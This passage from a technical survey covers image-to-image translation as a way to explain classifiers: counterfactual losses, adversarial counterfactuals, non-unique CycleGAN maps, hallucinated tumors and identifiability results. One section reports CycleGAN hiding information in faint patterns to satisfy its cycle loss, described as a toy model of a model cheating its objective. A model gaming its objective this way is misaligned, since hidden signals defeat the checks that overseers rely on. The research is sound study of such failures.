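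Bowen and Wilson suggest that the same artifacts could mislead conventional classifiers. This is plausible, but their translations aren't evidence of it, because the conventional network they trained for comparison wasn't used to make them. That network might rely on the scale bars or ignore them, just as the classifier of drawings ignores shape. Finding out would require removing a scale bar and checking whether the network's prediction changed.

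The distances also separated the lesions more by whether a dermatologist had wanted a biopsy than by whether they were malignant. Lesions that an expert had judged benign from the photograph formed a separate group, while benign lesions that had needed a biopsy overlapped with the melanomas. Although the labels recorded malignancy, the translator seems to have learned something closer to how suspicious a lesion looks.

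### Keeping the classifier out of the translator's training

Usually the classifier to be explained already exists. The cautious approach, which Narayanaswamy and colleagues took in the retinal study, is to train the translator on the images alone and run the classifier on the results afterwards. A generator that receives the classifier's gradients during training can learn which tiny pixel changes raise the target class's score. It could then add those changes to every output, where no person would see them.

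*Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) also leaves the audited classifier out of the generator's training. It uses the classifier afterwards to search among the images the generator can make, so the search is less likely to produce arbitrary patterns of pixels. A translator trained without the classifier can also be reused for other classifiers of the same classes.

If the classifier's prediction flips on a translation made this way, that is fairly good evidence that at least one of the changes matters to the classifier, because the translator could not tailor its changes to that classifier. The flip doesn't show which change matters. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) discard any translation to which the classifier gives a probability below 0.8 for the target class. They still describe the remaining pairs as useful for showing "data-intrinsic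 class differences", and run a further test to learn which features the classifier uses. The further test is necessary because a filter like theirs would keep all the blue squares.

### Putting the classifier in the training loss

The cost of separation is that many translations don't flip the classifier at all. Mertes and colleagues added their classifier loss to fix this, and also because a classifier may not use all the features that define a class, for instance when some are redundant. If $f$ outputs a pair of probabilities, $p_X$ for healthy lungs and $p_Y$ for pneumonia, the added loss is

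$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}(G, F, f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|f(G(x)) - (0,1)\|_2^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|f(F(y)) - (1,0)\|_2^2\big]$$

The left-hand term is zero only when the classifier is certain that a translated healthy lung has pneumonia, and the right-hand term is zero only when it is certain that a translated lung with pneumonia is healthy. Mertes and colleagues chose full certainty as the target because they wanted changes that laypeople could see. A target such as (0.49, 0.51) would keep the translations closer to the originals. They gave this loss and the identity loss a weight of 1 each, and the cycle loss a weight of 10.

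The classifier was an AlexNet, an early design of deep image network, which they trained to separate X-rays of normal lungs from X-rays with the cloudy areas that indicate pneumonia. It classified 91.7% of 2,972 test images correctly. They trained the translator on the same images as the classifier, then translated every test image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer:

| Translator | Normal lungs | Opaque lungs | All test images |
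|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 34.58% | 42.43% | 37.75% |
| With the classifier loss | 99.77% | 87.19% | 94.68% |

The translator trained to change the classifier's answer predictably did so more often, so the plain CycleGAN's result is more informative. Its translations left the classifier's answer unchanged for about 62% of the test images, although both models had learned from X-rays sorted by the same labels. The classifier's errors are much too rare to explain this.

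One likely reason is that the translations changed the images too little. The discriminators in this system score each patch of an image separately, and many patches of an X-ray with pneumonia look much like patches of a healthy one, so small changes may be enough to pass. The cycle loss also limits changes. Bowen and Wilson found that any cycle loss prevented meaningful changes to their skin lesion images, and they set its weight to zero. Narayanaswamy and colleagues had to apply their translator several times in a row before people could see what it did. Another possible reason is that the classifier relies on features the discriminators don't use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a translated image can pass the discriminator for the target class without the classifier assigning it to that class. A plain translation that nobody has run through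 the classifier is therefore evidence only about the images.

(Huber and colleagues' translator for game screens falls between these designs, because its loss uses an imitation of the agent in place of the agent itself.)

### What the classifier loss leaves unfixed

Adding the classifier loss wouldn't have saved the observer of the drawings. Let $s$ measure how square a translated drawing is, and let $p_Y$ now be the probability of class B. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the loss for one drawing is $2(1 - p_Y)^2$, and its slope with respect to shape is

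$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\, 2\,(1 - p_Y)^2 = -4\,(1 - p_Y)\,\frac{\partial p_Y}{\partial s} = 0$$

because this classifier's output doesn't depend on shape. So the added loss neither encourages the translator to change the shape nor discourages it. The adversarial loss still demands squares, and the cycle loss permits them because the reverse generator can turn every square back into a circle. The translator ends up making blue squares, exactly as before.

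A flip rate of 94.68% means that nearly every translation changed something that affects the classifier, but the classifier may not use everything that changed. In the X-ray translations, the visible change is in the opacity of the lungs, which is what the labels stand for. If the patients with pneumonia had also tended to lie down for their X-rays while the healthy ones stood, the translator could have changed signs of posture too, whether or not the classifier used them.

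The classifier loss can also introduce adversarial patterns, because it gives the generator the classifier's gradient, which adversarial attacks also use. A faint pattern that raises $p_Y$ reduces the loss as well as a visible cloud in the lung does, and the discriminator discourages such patterns only if it can detect them.

Strictly speaking, a pattern like that is a class-defining feature, since changing it alone changes the class the classifier assigns. But the person looking at the images can't see it, which makes a worse mistake possible than the one with the drawings, where the observer was at least right about color. A translator could make a visible change that the classifier ignores together with an invisible change that flips the class. The observer would then credit the visible feature, which had no effect.

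### Conditioning the generator on the classifier's output

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, give the classifier a larger role. They divide its output, a probability between 0 and 1, into equal bins of width $\delta$, and these bins take the place of the two domains. To explain the classification of an image $x$, they request a new image $x_\delta$ on which the output is higher by $\delta$:

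$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\, c_f(x, \delta)\big), \qquad f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the image, $c_f(x, \delta)$ is the number of the bin that contains $f(x) + \delta$, and the generator $G$ produces an image to match that bin. Part of the loss comes from a discriminator that checks whether an image looks real and fits its bin. Another part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and penalizes the generator when the classifier's output on $x_\delta$ differs from $f(x) + \delta$. Reconstruction and cycle losses keep the generated image consistent with the original. Stepping through the bins produces a series of images in which, for example, a face gradually starts to smile.

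The series makes subtle changes easier to notice and shows how the classifier's output rises from one image to the next. But the generator still has to match the real images in each bin. If the classifier of drawings gave every blue square a high score, the top bin would contain only blue squares, so the generator would change the shape along with the color.

The same problem affects one of the paper's tests. Singla and colleagues explained a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and found that the heart in the generated images grew as the requested output rose. They present this as agreement with the medical definition. The result shows that the generator learned the relevant anatomy without anyone specifying it. However, if a classifier detects cardiomegaly reasonably well, the images in its upper bins will show larger hearts even if it relies on something else that accompanies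 a large heart.

Their comparison of two classifiers is better evidence. They trained one smile detector on photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and another on photographs balanced by gender. They then used a separate network to check whether the explanations changed the apparent gender of the face:

| Classifier | Gender changed when adding a smile | Gender changed when removing a smile |
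|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased photographs | 12% | 35% |
| Trained on balanced photographs | 7% | 8% |

Both classifiers detect smiles, so if the translations reflected only the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces, the two rows should look alike. They don't, which suggests that the translations picked up something about the classifier. This inference holds only if both generators learned from the same photographs, because, as Singla and colleagues note, a generator that trains on biased data reproduces the bias. The balanced classifier also provides a baseline for judging whether 12% is high or is simply what this generator does to faces.

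The annotators had trouble seeing the difference. When asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender, they chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's explanations. Singla and colleagues observe that the difference is much easier to see when explanations of both classifiers are side by side, but that in practice nobody has an unbiased classifier to compare with.

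Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) tried to hold more of the image fixed in a later version for chest X-rays, *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*. Generators of this kind tend to drop small or unusual details, so the team added loss terms that use two other networks, one to outline the anatomy and one to detect foreign objects such as pacemakers. These terms discourage irrelevant changes, but only in features that someone has thought to list. They could also hide a shortcut. If a classifier had learned to treat a pacemaker as a sign of heart disease, an explanation that always kept the pacemaker in place would not reveal this.

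### Telling real counterfactuals from adversarial ones

A high flip rate is ambiguous when the classifier helps shape the images, because the search for a counterfactual can turn into an adversarial attack, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns.

The usual defense is still to require realism, according to the review of earlier methods in *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026). But requiring realism can make an explanation less accurate about the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that explanations from generative models often don't match how the classifier decides, and it prioritizes faithfulness to the classifier over a plausible appearance.

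Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a realistic image can still be an adversarial example. A classifier's output can rise or fall abruptly in small regions of the space of realistic images, in ways that don't reflect its general behavior. A search for the smallest change that flips the predicted class is likely to end up in one of these regions.

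Their test is to make a copy of the classifier by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. The copy starts from different random weights, so it should respond to the same broad features but not to quirks of the original's particular weights. They then compute a non-adversarial rate,

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both the original and the copy}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the original}}$$

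The table gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate, for three methods that use a diffusion model to search for counterfactuals. ACE is from Jeanneret and colleagues, DiME is an earlier related method, and SCE is Bender and colleagues' own.

| Task | ACE | DiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 99.0% / 98.0% | 100.0% / 91.0% | 81.0% / 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 51.0% / 80.4% | 92.0% / 64.1% | 91.0% / 97.8% |
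| Smiling faces with a misleading tag | 34.0% / 55.9% | 88.5% / 12.4% | 94.0% / 100.0% |
| Tissue samples from two hospitals | 56.5% / 29.2% | 93.0% / 44.6% | 53.0% / 100.0% |

On ordinary smiling faces, nearly all the counterfactuals pass. The worst result is for photographs where the researchers had added something like a copyright tag in the corner that correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the classifier on 88.5% of these, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy, so only about 11% of the photographs have a counterfactual that works on both. Judged by its flip rate alone, DiME would have seemed to do well. People would most want a reliable explanation in a case like this, where the classifier had a spurious feature to exploit.

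SCE gets its better scores partly by searching on a smoothed copy of the classifier. Bender and colleagues distill the classifier into a network whose output varies more gradually, follow its gradients, and stop once the original classifier flips. This gives SCE some advantage in the test, since counterfactuals found with one distilled copy seem especially likely to work on another. The test also can't prove that a counterfactual is genuine, because some adversarial patterns transfer between networks.

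Bender and colleagues also built a dataset that resembles the colored drawings. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and the class depends on how bright the square is. The background's brightness is correlated with the square's and covers more pixels, so the classifier learned to use the background. DiME flipped this classifier on 31.9% of images and scored zero on how often the background was the feature that changed. SCE flipped it on every image, usually by changing the background. Removing the smoothing from SCE lowered its flip rate to 2%. Realism does help, since removing the diffusion model instead lowered SCE's non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%.

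However, a distilled copy can't correct the mistake about the circles and squares. The copy reproduces the original classifier's reliance on color, so a blue square changes both classifiers' predictions and passes the test despite the irrelevant change of shape. SCE's separate mechanism that favors changing few features at a time is more relevant to this problem.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to remove adversarial patterns by pruning the adversarial part of the classifier's gradient. They use an attribution map to choose the region to alter and a diffusion model to produce the new image. They aim to explain ordinary classifiers without using a second classifier made robust to adversarial attacks.

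*Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023) changes the classifier instead. It merges the classifier and the discriminator into one network with three outputs (healthy, damaged and fake) and trains it together with the generator. When the generator produces a pattern that fools the network, that pattern becomes a training example of a fake. On photographs of apples with worm damage, the best network's accuracy barely changed (98.0% to 97.9%), but a smaller network, ResNet-18, fell from 93.2% to 83.6%. The method is a reasonable way to build a new classifier, but it can't explain one already in use, because the training produces a different model.

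*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a procedure in which a teacher, either a human expert or a trusted network, judges whether each counterfactual image really belongs to the new class. If the classifier now detects a smile, the counterfactual is "true" when the person in the image is smiling and "false" when the mouth hasn't moved and a watermark has become bolder. The word "false" is a little misleading, because such a counterfactual accurately explains a classifier that relies on watermarks, so it is useful to an auditor.

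But a teacher would also reject an adversarial image, since the person in it isn't smiling either. Many false counterfactuals could therefore mean either that the classifier relies on a spurious feature or that the search has found adversarial patterns. Delzer and Bender generate their counterfactuals with SCE, whose smoothing should make adversarial patterns less common. Someone still has to look at the rejected images to see whether anything visible has changed.

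## Why a successful translation may not be the right one

The observer of the circles and squares reached a wrong conclusion even though the translator changed every distinguishing feature and nothing else. Real translators aren't guaranteed to do that. Many different translators can satisfy CycleGAN's adversarial and cycle losses. Some also change features unrelated to the difference between the domains, and some show only part of that difference.

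### Many translators fit the data equally well

Suppose domain $X$ contains neutral faces, domain $Y$ contains smiling faces, and half the people in each wear glasses. For simplicity, assume the glasses are identical and wearing them is unrelated to anything else about a face. The translator we want, $G$, adds a smile. Let $A$ be the operation that removes glasses from everyone wearing them and puts them on everyone else. Half the people still wear glasses afterwards, so $A$ rearranges the faces in $X$ without changing their distribution.

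A translator that applies $A$ and then $G$ adds a smile and swaps the glasses. Its outputs are smiling faces, half of them with glasses, exactly like the faces in $Y$, so even a perfect discriminator can't object. For the return trip, apply $F$, which removes the smile, and then $A^{-1}$, which swaps the glasses back:

$$A^{-1}(F(G(A(x)))) = A^{-1}(A(x)) = x, \qquad G(A(A^{-1}(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y$$

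The cycle loss is therefore zero. CycleGAN's identity loss doesn't rule this translator out either. It tests $G$ only on faces that are already smiling, so a network can learn to swap glasses on neutral faces and leave smiling ones unchanged.

Someone who sees a smile appear and a pair of glasses vanish in one of these translations has no reason to treat the two changes differently. Looking at many translations helps, because $A$ preserves the distribution and so adds glasses as often as it removes them, whereas smiles only ever appear. But this check works only for features that someone has noticed and can count.

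Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that, given one pair of generators with zero CycleGAN loss, every distribution-preserving rearrangement of $X$ yields another such pair, and that there are no others. So there are exactly as many zero-loss pairs as rearrangements. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, showed that a continuous rearrangement exists for any distribution whose density is continuous and positive on a connected region without holes.

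Networks can also learn these rearrangements in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between two domains of handwritten digits drawn from the same dataset. The natural solution is to return every digit unchanged, but the network tended to permute the digits, for example by swapping 2s and 6s. The ten digits are about equally common, so exchanging two of them hardly affects the distribution. The same is true of reversing any feature that about half the images have. In a collection of faces, the person's sex is often such a feature.

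An obvious remedy is to penalize the translator for moving an image far from where it started. Moriakov and colleagues analyze a loss of this kind, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}$, which adds the average distance between each image and its own translation, with weight $\alpha$. They show that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G \circ A,\, A^{-1} \circ F) \;\le\; \max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G, F) + 2\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\|A(x) - x\|$$

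where $C$ limits how much $A^{-1}$ can stretch distances. The last term is small when $A$ changes few pixels, so the penalty gives little protection against small unwanted changes. A larger $\alpha$ makes them more expensive, but it also discourages the changes one wants.

In a test on brain scans without the penalty, mirroring the translated images left to right raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although it made the images much less accurate (the signal-to-noise ratio against the true scans fell from 23.8 to 15.4). With a penalty weight of 10, mirroring raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, so the penalty separated the two solutions. But it barely improved the accuracy of the unmirrored translations, whose signal-to-noise ratio rose from 23.8 to 24.6.

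### Unequal proportions and hallucinated tumors

The glasses were equally common in both domains, so the translator could have left them alone. It can't do that with a feature that is more common in one domain. Suppose 50% of the neutral faces and 10% of the smiling faces wear hats, perhaps because many of the neutral photographs come from a ski resort. To match the smiling faces, the translator must remove hats from at least 40 of every 100 neutral faces, even if hats have nothing to do with smiling. In general, if a share $p$ of $X$ and a share $q$ of $Y$ have some feature, a translator whose output matches $Y$ must change that feature in at least a share $|p - q|$ of the images.

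This is technically correct behavior, because hats are more common in one domain than in the other and so are a distinguishing feature. But the person who wanted to learn about smiles gets pictures in which hats disappear, and which 40 people lose their hats may be arbitrary.

The same arithmetic weakens the premise that the translator shows every difference. If hats appear in 50% of one domain's images and 45% of the other's, the translator may add or remove a hat in as few as 5 images in 100. Someone who looks at 20 randomly chosen translations then has about a 36% chance of seeing no hat change.

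Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, used brain scans to test the effect of unequal proportions. They trained models to translate one type of MRI image (Flair) into another (T1), which shows the same tissue with different contrast. A correct translation should keep any tumor. The data were 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumors, with 300 set aside for testing. They kept the share of images with tumors at 50% in the source domain and varied it from 0% to 100% in the target domain, in eleven steps. At each step they trained a CycleGAN and, for comparison, two translators that learned from matched pairs of scans, for a total of 33 models. They then used a separate classifier, with 80% accuracy, to detect tumors in the translated test images.

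CycleGAN produced a larger share of translations that the classifier labeled as tumors when the target domain contained a larger share of tumors. The model whose T1 training images were all healthy removed tumors from sick patients' scans, and the one whose T1 training images all had tumors added them to healthy patients' scans. Even where the classifier labeled every model's translation correctly, the tumors visibly shrank or grew with the share of tumors in the target domain. The most stable model was trained on matched pairs to minimize pixel error, with no adversarial loss, but it also failed on tumors when its training data contained none.

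Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors shouldn't use such images for diagnosis. The translations could also mislead someone comparing the domains. They reflected a real difference between the two sets of images, but it came from how the scans were collected rather than from the types of scan.

*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra loss that preserves marked regions, such as an outlined tumor. This works only for features that someone already knows to protect. *StegoGAN* (2024) addresses the more extreme case in which the target domain contains classes that the source domain lacks.

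### Hidden signals and lost variety

The missing hats also create a problem when $F$ translates the faces back. Of every 100 translated faces, 90 have no hat, and 40 of those 90 had one originally. To satisfy the cycle loss, $F$ must put hats back on exactly those 40. Unless something visible sets them apart, $F$ can do this only if $G$ has left some mark on their pictures.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN can hide details of the original image in its translation. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, then translated new photographs into maps and back. The photographs came back nearly identical, including details that the maps didn't seem to contain. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared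 in the reconstructed photograph, even though the map showed that area as solid gray.

Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map and found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked solid. To test whether the reverse generator was using this pattern, they added noise to the map before translating it back. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 raised the reconstruction error almost to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

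They also edited a tree into the original photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both faint changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees.

Cycle consistency encourages this behavior because many photographs, with different roof colors or tree positions, correspond to the same map. An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for the reverse generator to rebuild the original photograph. Hiding the missing details in the map lowers the cycle loss, and it barely raises the adversarial loss as long as the discriminator doesn't detect the pattern. The two generators learn the code together. Chu and colleagues describe the training as a continuing adversarial attack on the reverse generator, which aids the attack by becoming more sensitive to small changes in the map. As training progressed, they could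 make the reverse generator produce a photograph of their choice with ever smaller changes to a map.

People discussing AI alignment online have used this case as a toy model of misalignment, because the model couldn't meet its training objective without cheating. *Focus on Content Not Noise* describes the same shortcut in a practical setting, where CycleGAN generates microscope images from outlines of cell nuclei. The hidden information partly explains why the images don't match the outlines.

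So cycle consistency is weaker protection than it appears, because a translator can remove a feature from view and still hide enough information in the image to restore it. A classifier might also respond to this hidden pattern. A quick check is to compress the translated image slightly and run the classifier again, since compression should destroy the pattern and leave the smile.

Hidden storage also makes it easier for a generator to lose variety. Suppose 10% of the people in both domains wear hats, but the generator has never learned to draw smiling people in hats. It will then remove every hat. The adversarial loss may not correct this, because the discriminator evaluates one image at a time and a smiling face without a hat looks real. The cycle loss should penalize the removal, unless the generator stores the hat in a faint pattern. An observer would conclude that hats belong to the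 neutral class, although they are equally common in both. Counting hats in the translations and in the real target images would reveal the mistake, but only if someone thinks to check for them.

### What would make the right map unique

Many bad translators fit the data, yet horses normally turn into zebras in the same pose. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) asked why a system that translates handbags into shoes doesn't turn striped bags into checkered shoes and checkered bags into striped ones, which would satisfy both losses. They hypothesized that the map people want is usually the simplest one that produces realistic output. A map with an added rearrangement is more complicated, so a network of limited size can't learn it.

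They illustrate this with two line segments. Domain $A$ consists of the points $(x_1, 0.5)$ and domain $B$ of the points $(x_1, 2)$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Infinitely many maps turn one segment into the other, for example by cutting it into pieces and shuffling them. But a network with a single hidden layer of two units can learn only two of these maps. One keeps $x_1$, and the other replaces it with $1 - x_1$, which flips the segment end to end, so restricting the network to simple maps rules out the shuffles but not the flip.

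Galanti and colleagues measure complexity by the number of layers in the smallest network that can compute the map. To test the hypothesis, they used DiscoGAN, a translator similar to CycleGAN, to turn photographs of men into photographs of women, and varied its number of layers. The first row measures how far the outputs are from real photographs of women (lower is better). The second measures how similar each face is to its translation, according to a face-recognition network (higher is better).

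| Layers | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target domain | 0.527 | 0.203 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Similarity to original face | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.089 |

With four layers, the outputs don't look like women. With eight or more, they do, but they have much less in common with the original men, so six layers is a compromise. The best depth also depends on the task. When the translator was removing eyeglasses, the similarity fell sharply only at ten layers, from 0.347 at eight to 0.114.

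To use this result in practice, one would have to find the smallest adequate network for every pair of domains and have an independent way to check whether the translations still correspond to their originals. Galanti and colleagues suggest training a small network first and then a larger one that has to stay close to it, which gives better images while mostly keeping the alignment. Their theorem bounds the number of simplest maps by the number of simple rearrangements. It assumes that a network's function determines its weights, apart from trivial changes, which they could prove for their type of network only when it has one hidden layer.

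Galanti and colleagues also expected simple rearrangements to be rare. They trained networks to translate a set of images to itself, rewarding them for changing the images, and found no rearrangement that could be translated back to the originals. Moriakov and colleagues' networks, however, did permute digits. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the datasets and networks differed and digits are unusually easy to exchange. But some of Galanti and colleagues' networks returned the original image with a different background color, a change that could mislead someone looking for a classifier's concepts.

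A bigger worry is that the simplest map may not be the right one. A rule that paints stripes on everything in the middle of a photograph is simpler than one that distinguishes the horse from its rider.

Shrestha and Fu's condition relies on labels instead. They divide both domains into matching groups and train the translator to match each group separately. In the face example, neutral people with glasses would have to become smiling people with glasses, so a translator that swaps the glasses would fail. For the map to be unique, the groups must be sufficiently diverse, meaning that any two separate regions of the image space contain different proportions of at least one group's images. Dividing the faces by glasses isn't enough if half of each group wears hats, because a translator could still swap the hats.

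If any given pair of groups fails this condition with probability at most $\rho$, Shrestha and Fu's theorem says that the translator is the right one with probability at least

$$1 - \rho^{\,I(I-1)/2}$$

where $I$ is the number of groups. With $\rho = 0.5$ and four groups, this is about 98%. The figure seems to rely on the pairs failing independently, which groups defined by related attributes may not do. Nobody can check the condition directly for photographs either, since it covers every possible pair of regions. A second theorem is reassuring on this point. If the condition fails only within regions of diameter at most $r$, the error is at most $2rL$, where $L$ limits how sharply the correct translator can respond to changes in its input.

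The experiments used tasks with known answers. One task was to turn outlines of shoes into photographs of the same shoes rotated by 90 degrees, with the type of shoe as the label. The proposed method's photographs were closer to the correct ones, scoring 0.29 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.43 for the plain CycleGAN losses. For faces, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labeled each picture by sex and by whether the hair was black.

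These labels make it harder to discover unknown features with this method, just as always keeping pacemakers in place could hide a shortcut. Someone studying the smile detector trained on gender-biased photographs might label the faces by sex to prevent arbitrary changes, and the explanation would then hide the detector's bias.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, need far less labeling. In theory, a single matched pair is enough if each part of the input affects only a few parts of the output. They express this through the Jacobian $J_g(x)$, a table of how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, and look for the translator $g$ with the fewest nonzero entries that matches the target distribution and gets the known pair right:

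$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_x\|J_g(x)\|_0 \quad \text{s.t.} \quad g(x) \sim p_Y, \quad g(x^{(1)}) = y^{(1)}, \quad g \text{ invertible}$$

The proof has three steps. First, minimizing the number of entries rules out every translator except those that differ from the right one by reordering the input's coordinates and transforming each coordinate separately. Matching the distribution then leaves only a finite number of those. Finally, a randomly chosen matched pair eliminates all the wrong ones with probability one. In the glasses example, a neutral face with glasses, matched to the same face smiling with glasses, rules out the swap.

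On digits rotated by 90 degrees, one pair gave an error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for Shrestha and Fu's method and 0.60 for CycleGAN. The rotated shoes needed ten pairs, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimization and to real images only approximately meeting the assumptions. Rotation suits the method well because each output pixel depends on a single input pixel. The method is probably not well suited to aging a face or changing a dog into a cat.

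To explain a classifier, the ten pairs would have to match images with their correct counterfactuals, and someone who could supply even that few would already know much of what the translator is supposed to find out. All the results about labels and pairs also assume that each image has exactly one correct partner in the other domain. That is true of a digit and its rotated copy, but no particular zebra is the correct partner of a given horse.

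### Domains with little in common

The idea of a right partner for each image becomes less meaningful as the two domains become less alike. In *TraVeLGAN*, Amodio and Krishnaswamy (2019) tried to translate pictures of abacuses into pictures of crosswords. A cycle-consistent translator turned every black bead into a white square and every gap into a black one. This mapping is easy to reverse, but it didn't produce a realistic crossword. They had to reduce the weight of the cycle loss to 0.1 to get such translators to change their difficult images at all, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a weight of 10.

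*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) shows the same bias toward small changes in an experiment with points on a plane. CycleGAN found a sensible map when the target lay close to the source, but not when the target was also rotated. According to *Integrating Categorical Semantics into Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2020), researchers have mostly applied unpaired translators to domains where translation requires little change of shape.

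Amodio and Krishnaswamy replaced cycle consistency with a condition on pairs of images. A third network, $S$, turns every image into a list of numbers, and the difference between two images should stay the same after translation:

$$S(x_i) - S(x_j) \approx S(G(x_i)) - S(G(x_j))$$

For example, if an object is further to the left in one photograph than in another, their translations should differ in a similar way. This requirement allows much larger changes. In one case, a Van Gogh portrait became a photograph of a rocky outcrop, and the man's blue clothes became sky. The translation is inventive, but it would be hard to learn from it how portraits differ from landscapes. When the same system added or removed glasses, it sometimes also changed the hair color or the background.

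Fortunately, the domains in an audit are often similar, such as X-rays that a classifier calls healthy and X-rays that it calls diseased, or screens from the same game. For a classifier of thousands of everyday objects, translation is more useful between similar classes than between unrelated classes such as abacuses and crosswords.

### Whether newer methods choose a better map

Diffusion and flow-based translators produce better images than CycleGAN, but image quality doesn't determine whether each image is translated to the right counterpart. Shrestha and colleagues classify flow matching and Schrödinger bridges (a relative of diffusion that carries one distribution to another along noisy paths) as methods that still depend on matching distributions. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) adapts Shrestha and Fu's matching of groups to flow matching. This adaptation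 would be unnecessary if flow matching found the right map by itself.

Optimal transport at least states a rule for choosing. Among all maps $T$ that turn $X$ into $Y$, it selects the one with the lowest average cost:

$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[c(x, T(x))\big] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad T(x) \sim p_Y$$

If $c$ measures the distance between an image and its translation, swapping the glasses adds unnecessary cost, so the chosen map doesn't change them, though it still has to remove 40 hats. How well this rule works depends on the choice of cost. If the cost is pixel distance, the rotated digit closest to an upright 7 may well not be a 7, which is why *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* argues that the cost has to contain information about the task. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* likewise gets its guarantees by assuming a particular kind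 of minimal change between domains.

*Extremal Domain Translation with Neural Optimal Transport* (2023) goes further and seeks the output most similar to the input that still belongs to the target domain. Some smiling people wear hats, so a translator that achieved this could let everyone keep theirs. This prevents the hallucinated changes that unequal proportions force on other translators, but it can also hide real differences between the domains. If 95% of the smiling people in a dataset were men, the same translator would leave women as women, since smiling women exist in the target domain. An auditor would then learn nothing about the gender difference, which the classifier may well be using. Whether a translator should match proportions therefore depends on the purpose.

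CounterFlow, the flow-based method that Sevellec and colleagues developed, makes its choice of map through pairing. At each training step, it draws a batch of images from the source class and another from the target class. An autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes, then supplies a measure of similarity, and the method pairs each source image $x_0$ with the target image $x_1$ whose code is nearest. The network learns to move images along the straight line between the two:

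$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v_\theta(x_t, t, y_0, y_1) \approx x_1 - x_0$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the learned velocity, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the source and target classes. Another loss rewards movement that makes the classifier predict $y_1$. Two source images may share a partner, and some target images may have none, so the pairing doesn't preserve the target's proportions. Which features stay the same depends on the autoencoder. If its codes record whether someone is wearing a hat, people in hats will tend to be paired with each other, but small details the codes omit can change arbitrarily.

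Sevellec and colleagues compared this with random pairing on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They measured distance from the source class using Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means closer. The values aren't comparable between the two datasets.

| Dataset | Pairing | Flip rate | Distance from source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 99.4% | 3634 |
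| MNIST | Nearest code | 99.6% | 3225 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.9% | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest code | 100.0% | 117 |

Pairing by code kept the results closer to the source class, which is an improvement if one wants small changes. But the flip rates are almost the same, so an auditor who looked only at those couldn't tell the two translators apart, even though they learned from different pairs. Neither dataset includes correct counterfactuals, so the experiment can't show which translator comes closer to them.

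With CounterFlow, unlike a single-step translator, one can run the classifier on every image along the path. In most of the examples Sevellec and colleagues show, the predicted class changes early, and they describe the rest of the path as making the new class plausible. The finished translation therefore contains many changes that weren't needed to flip this classifier's prediction.

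## Separating features that change together

Running the classifier along CounterFlow's path shows when the predicted class changes, but several features may have changed together by then. Finding out which one mattered requires changing them one at a time, as we did with the red square and the blue circle for the classifiers of drawings. Those shapes are easy to draw, but doing the same with photographs requires a generator with a separate control for each feature.

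A generator makes an image from a list of numbers. Researchers call these numbers disentangled if changing one of them changes one feature of the image and leaves the others alone. Disentangled numbers would make an audit simple, because an auditor could change each number in turn, run the classifier, and record how much its output changes. Getting disentangled numbers is hard when nobody has labeled the features.

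### Why unlabeled images don't determine the controls

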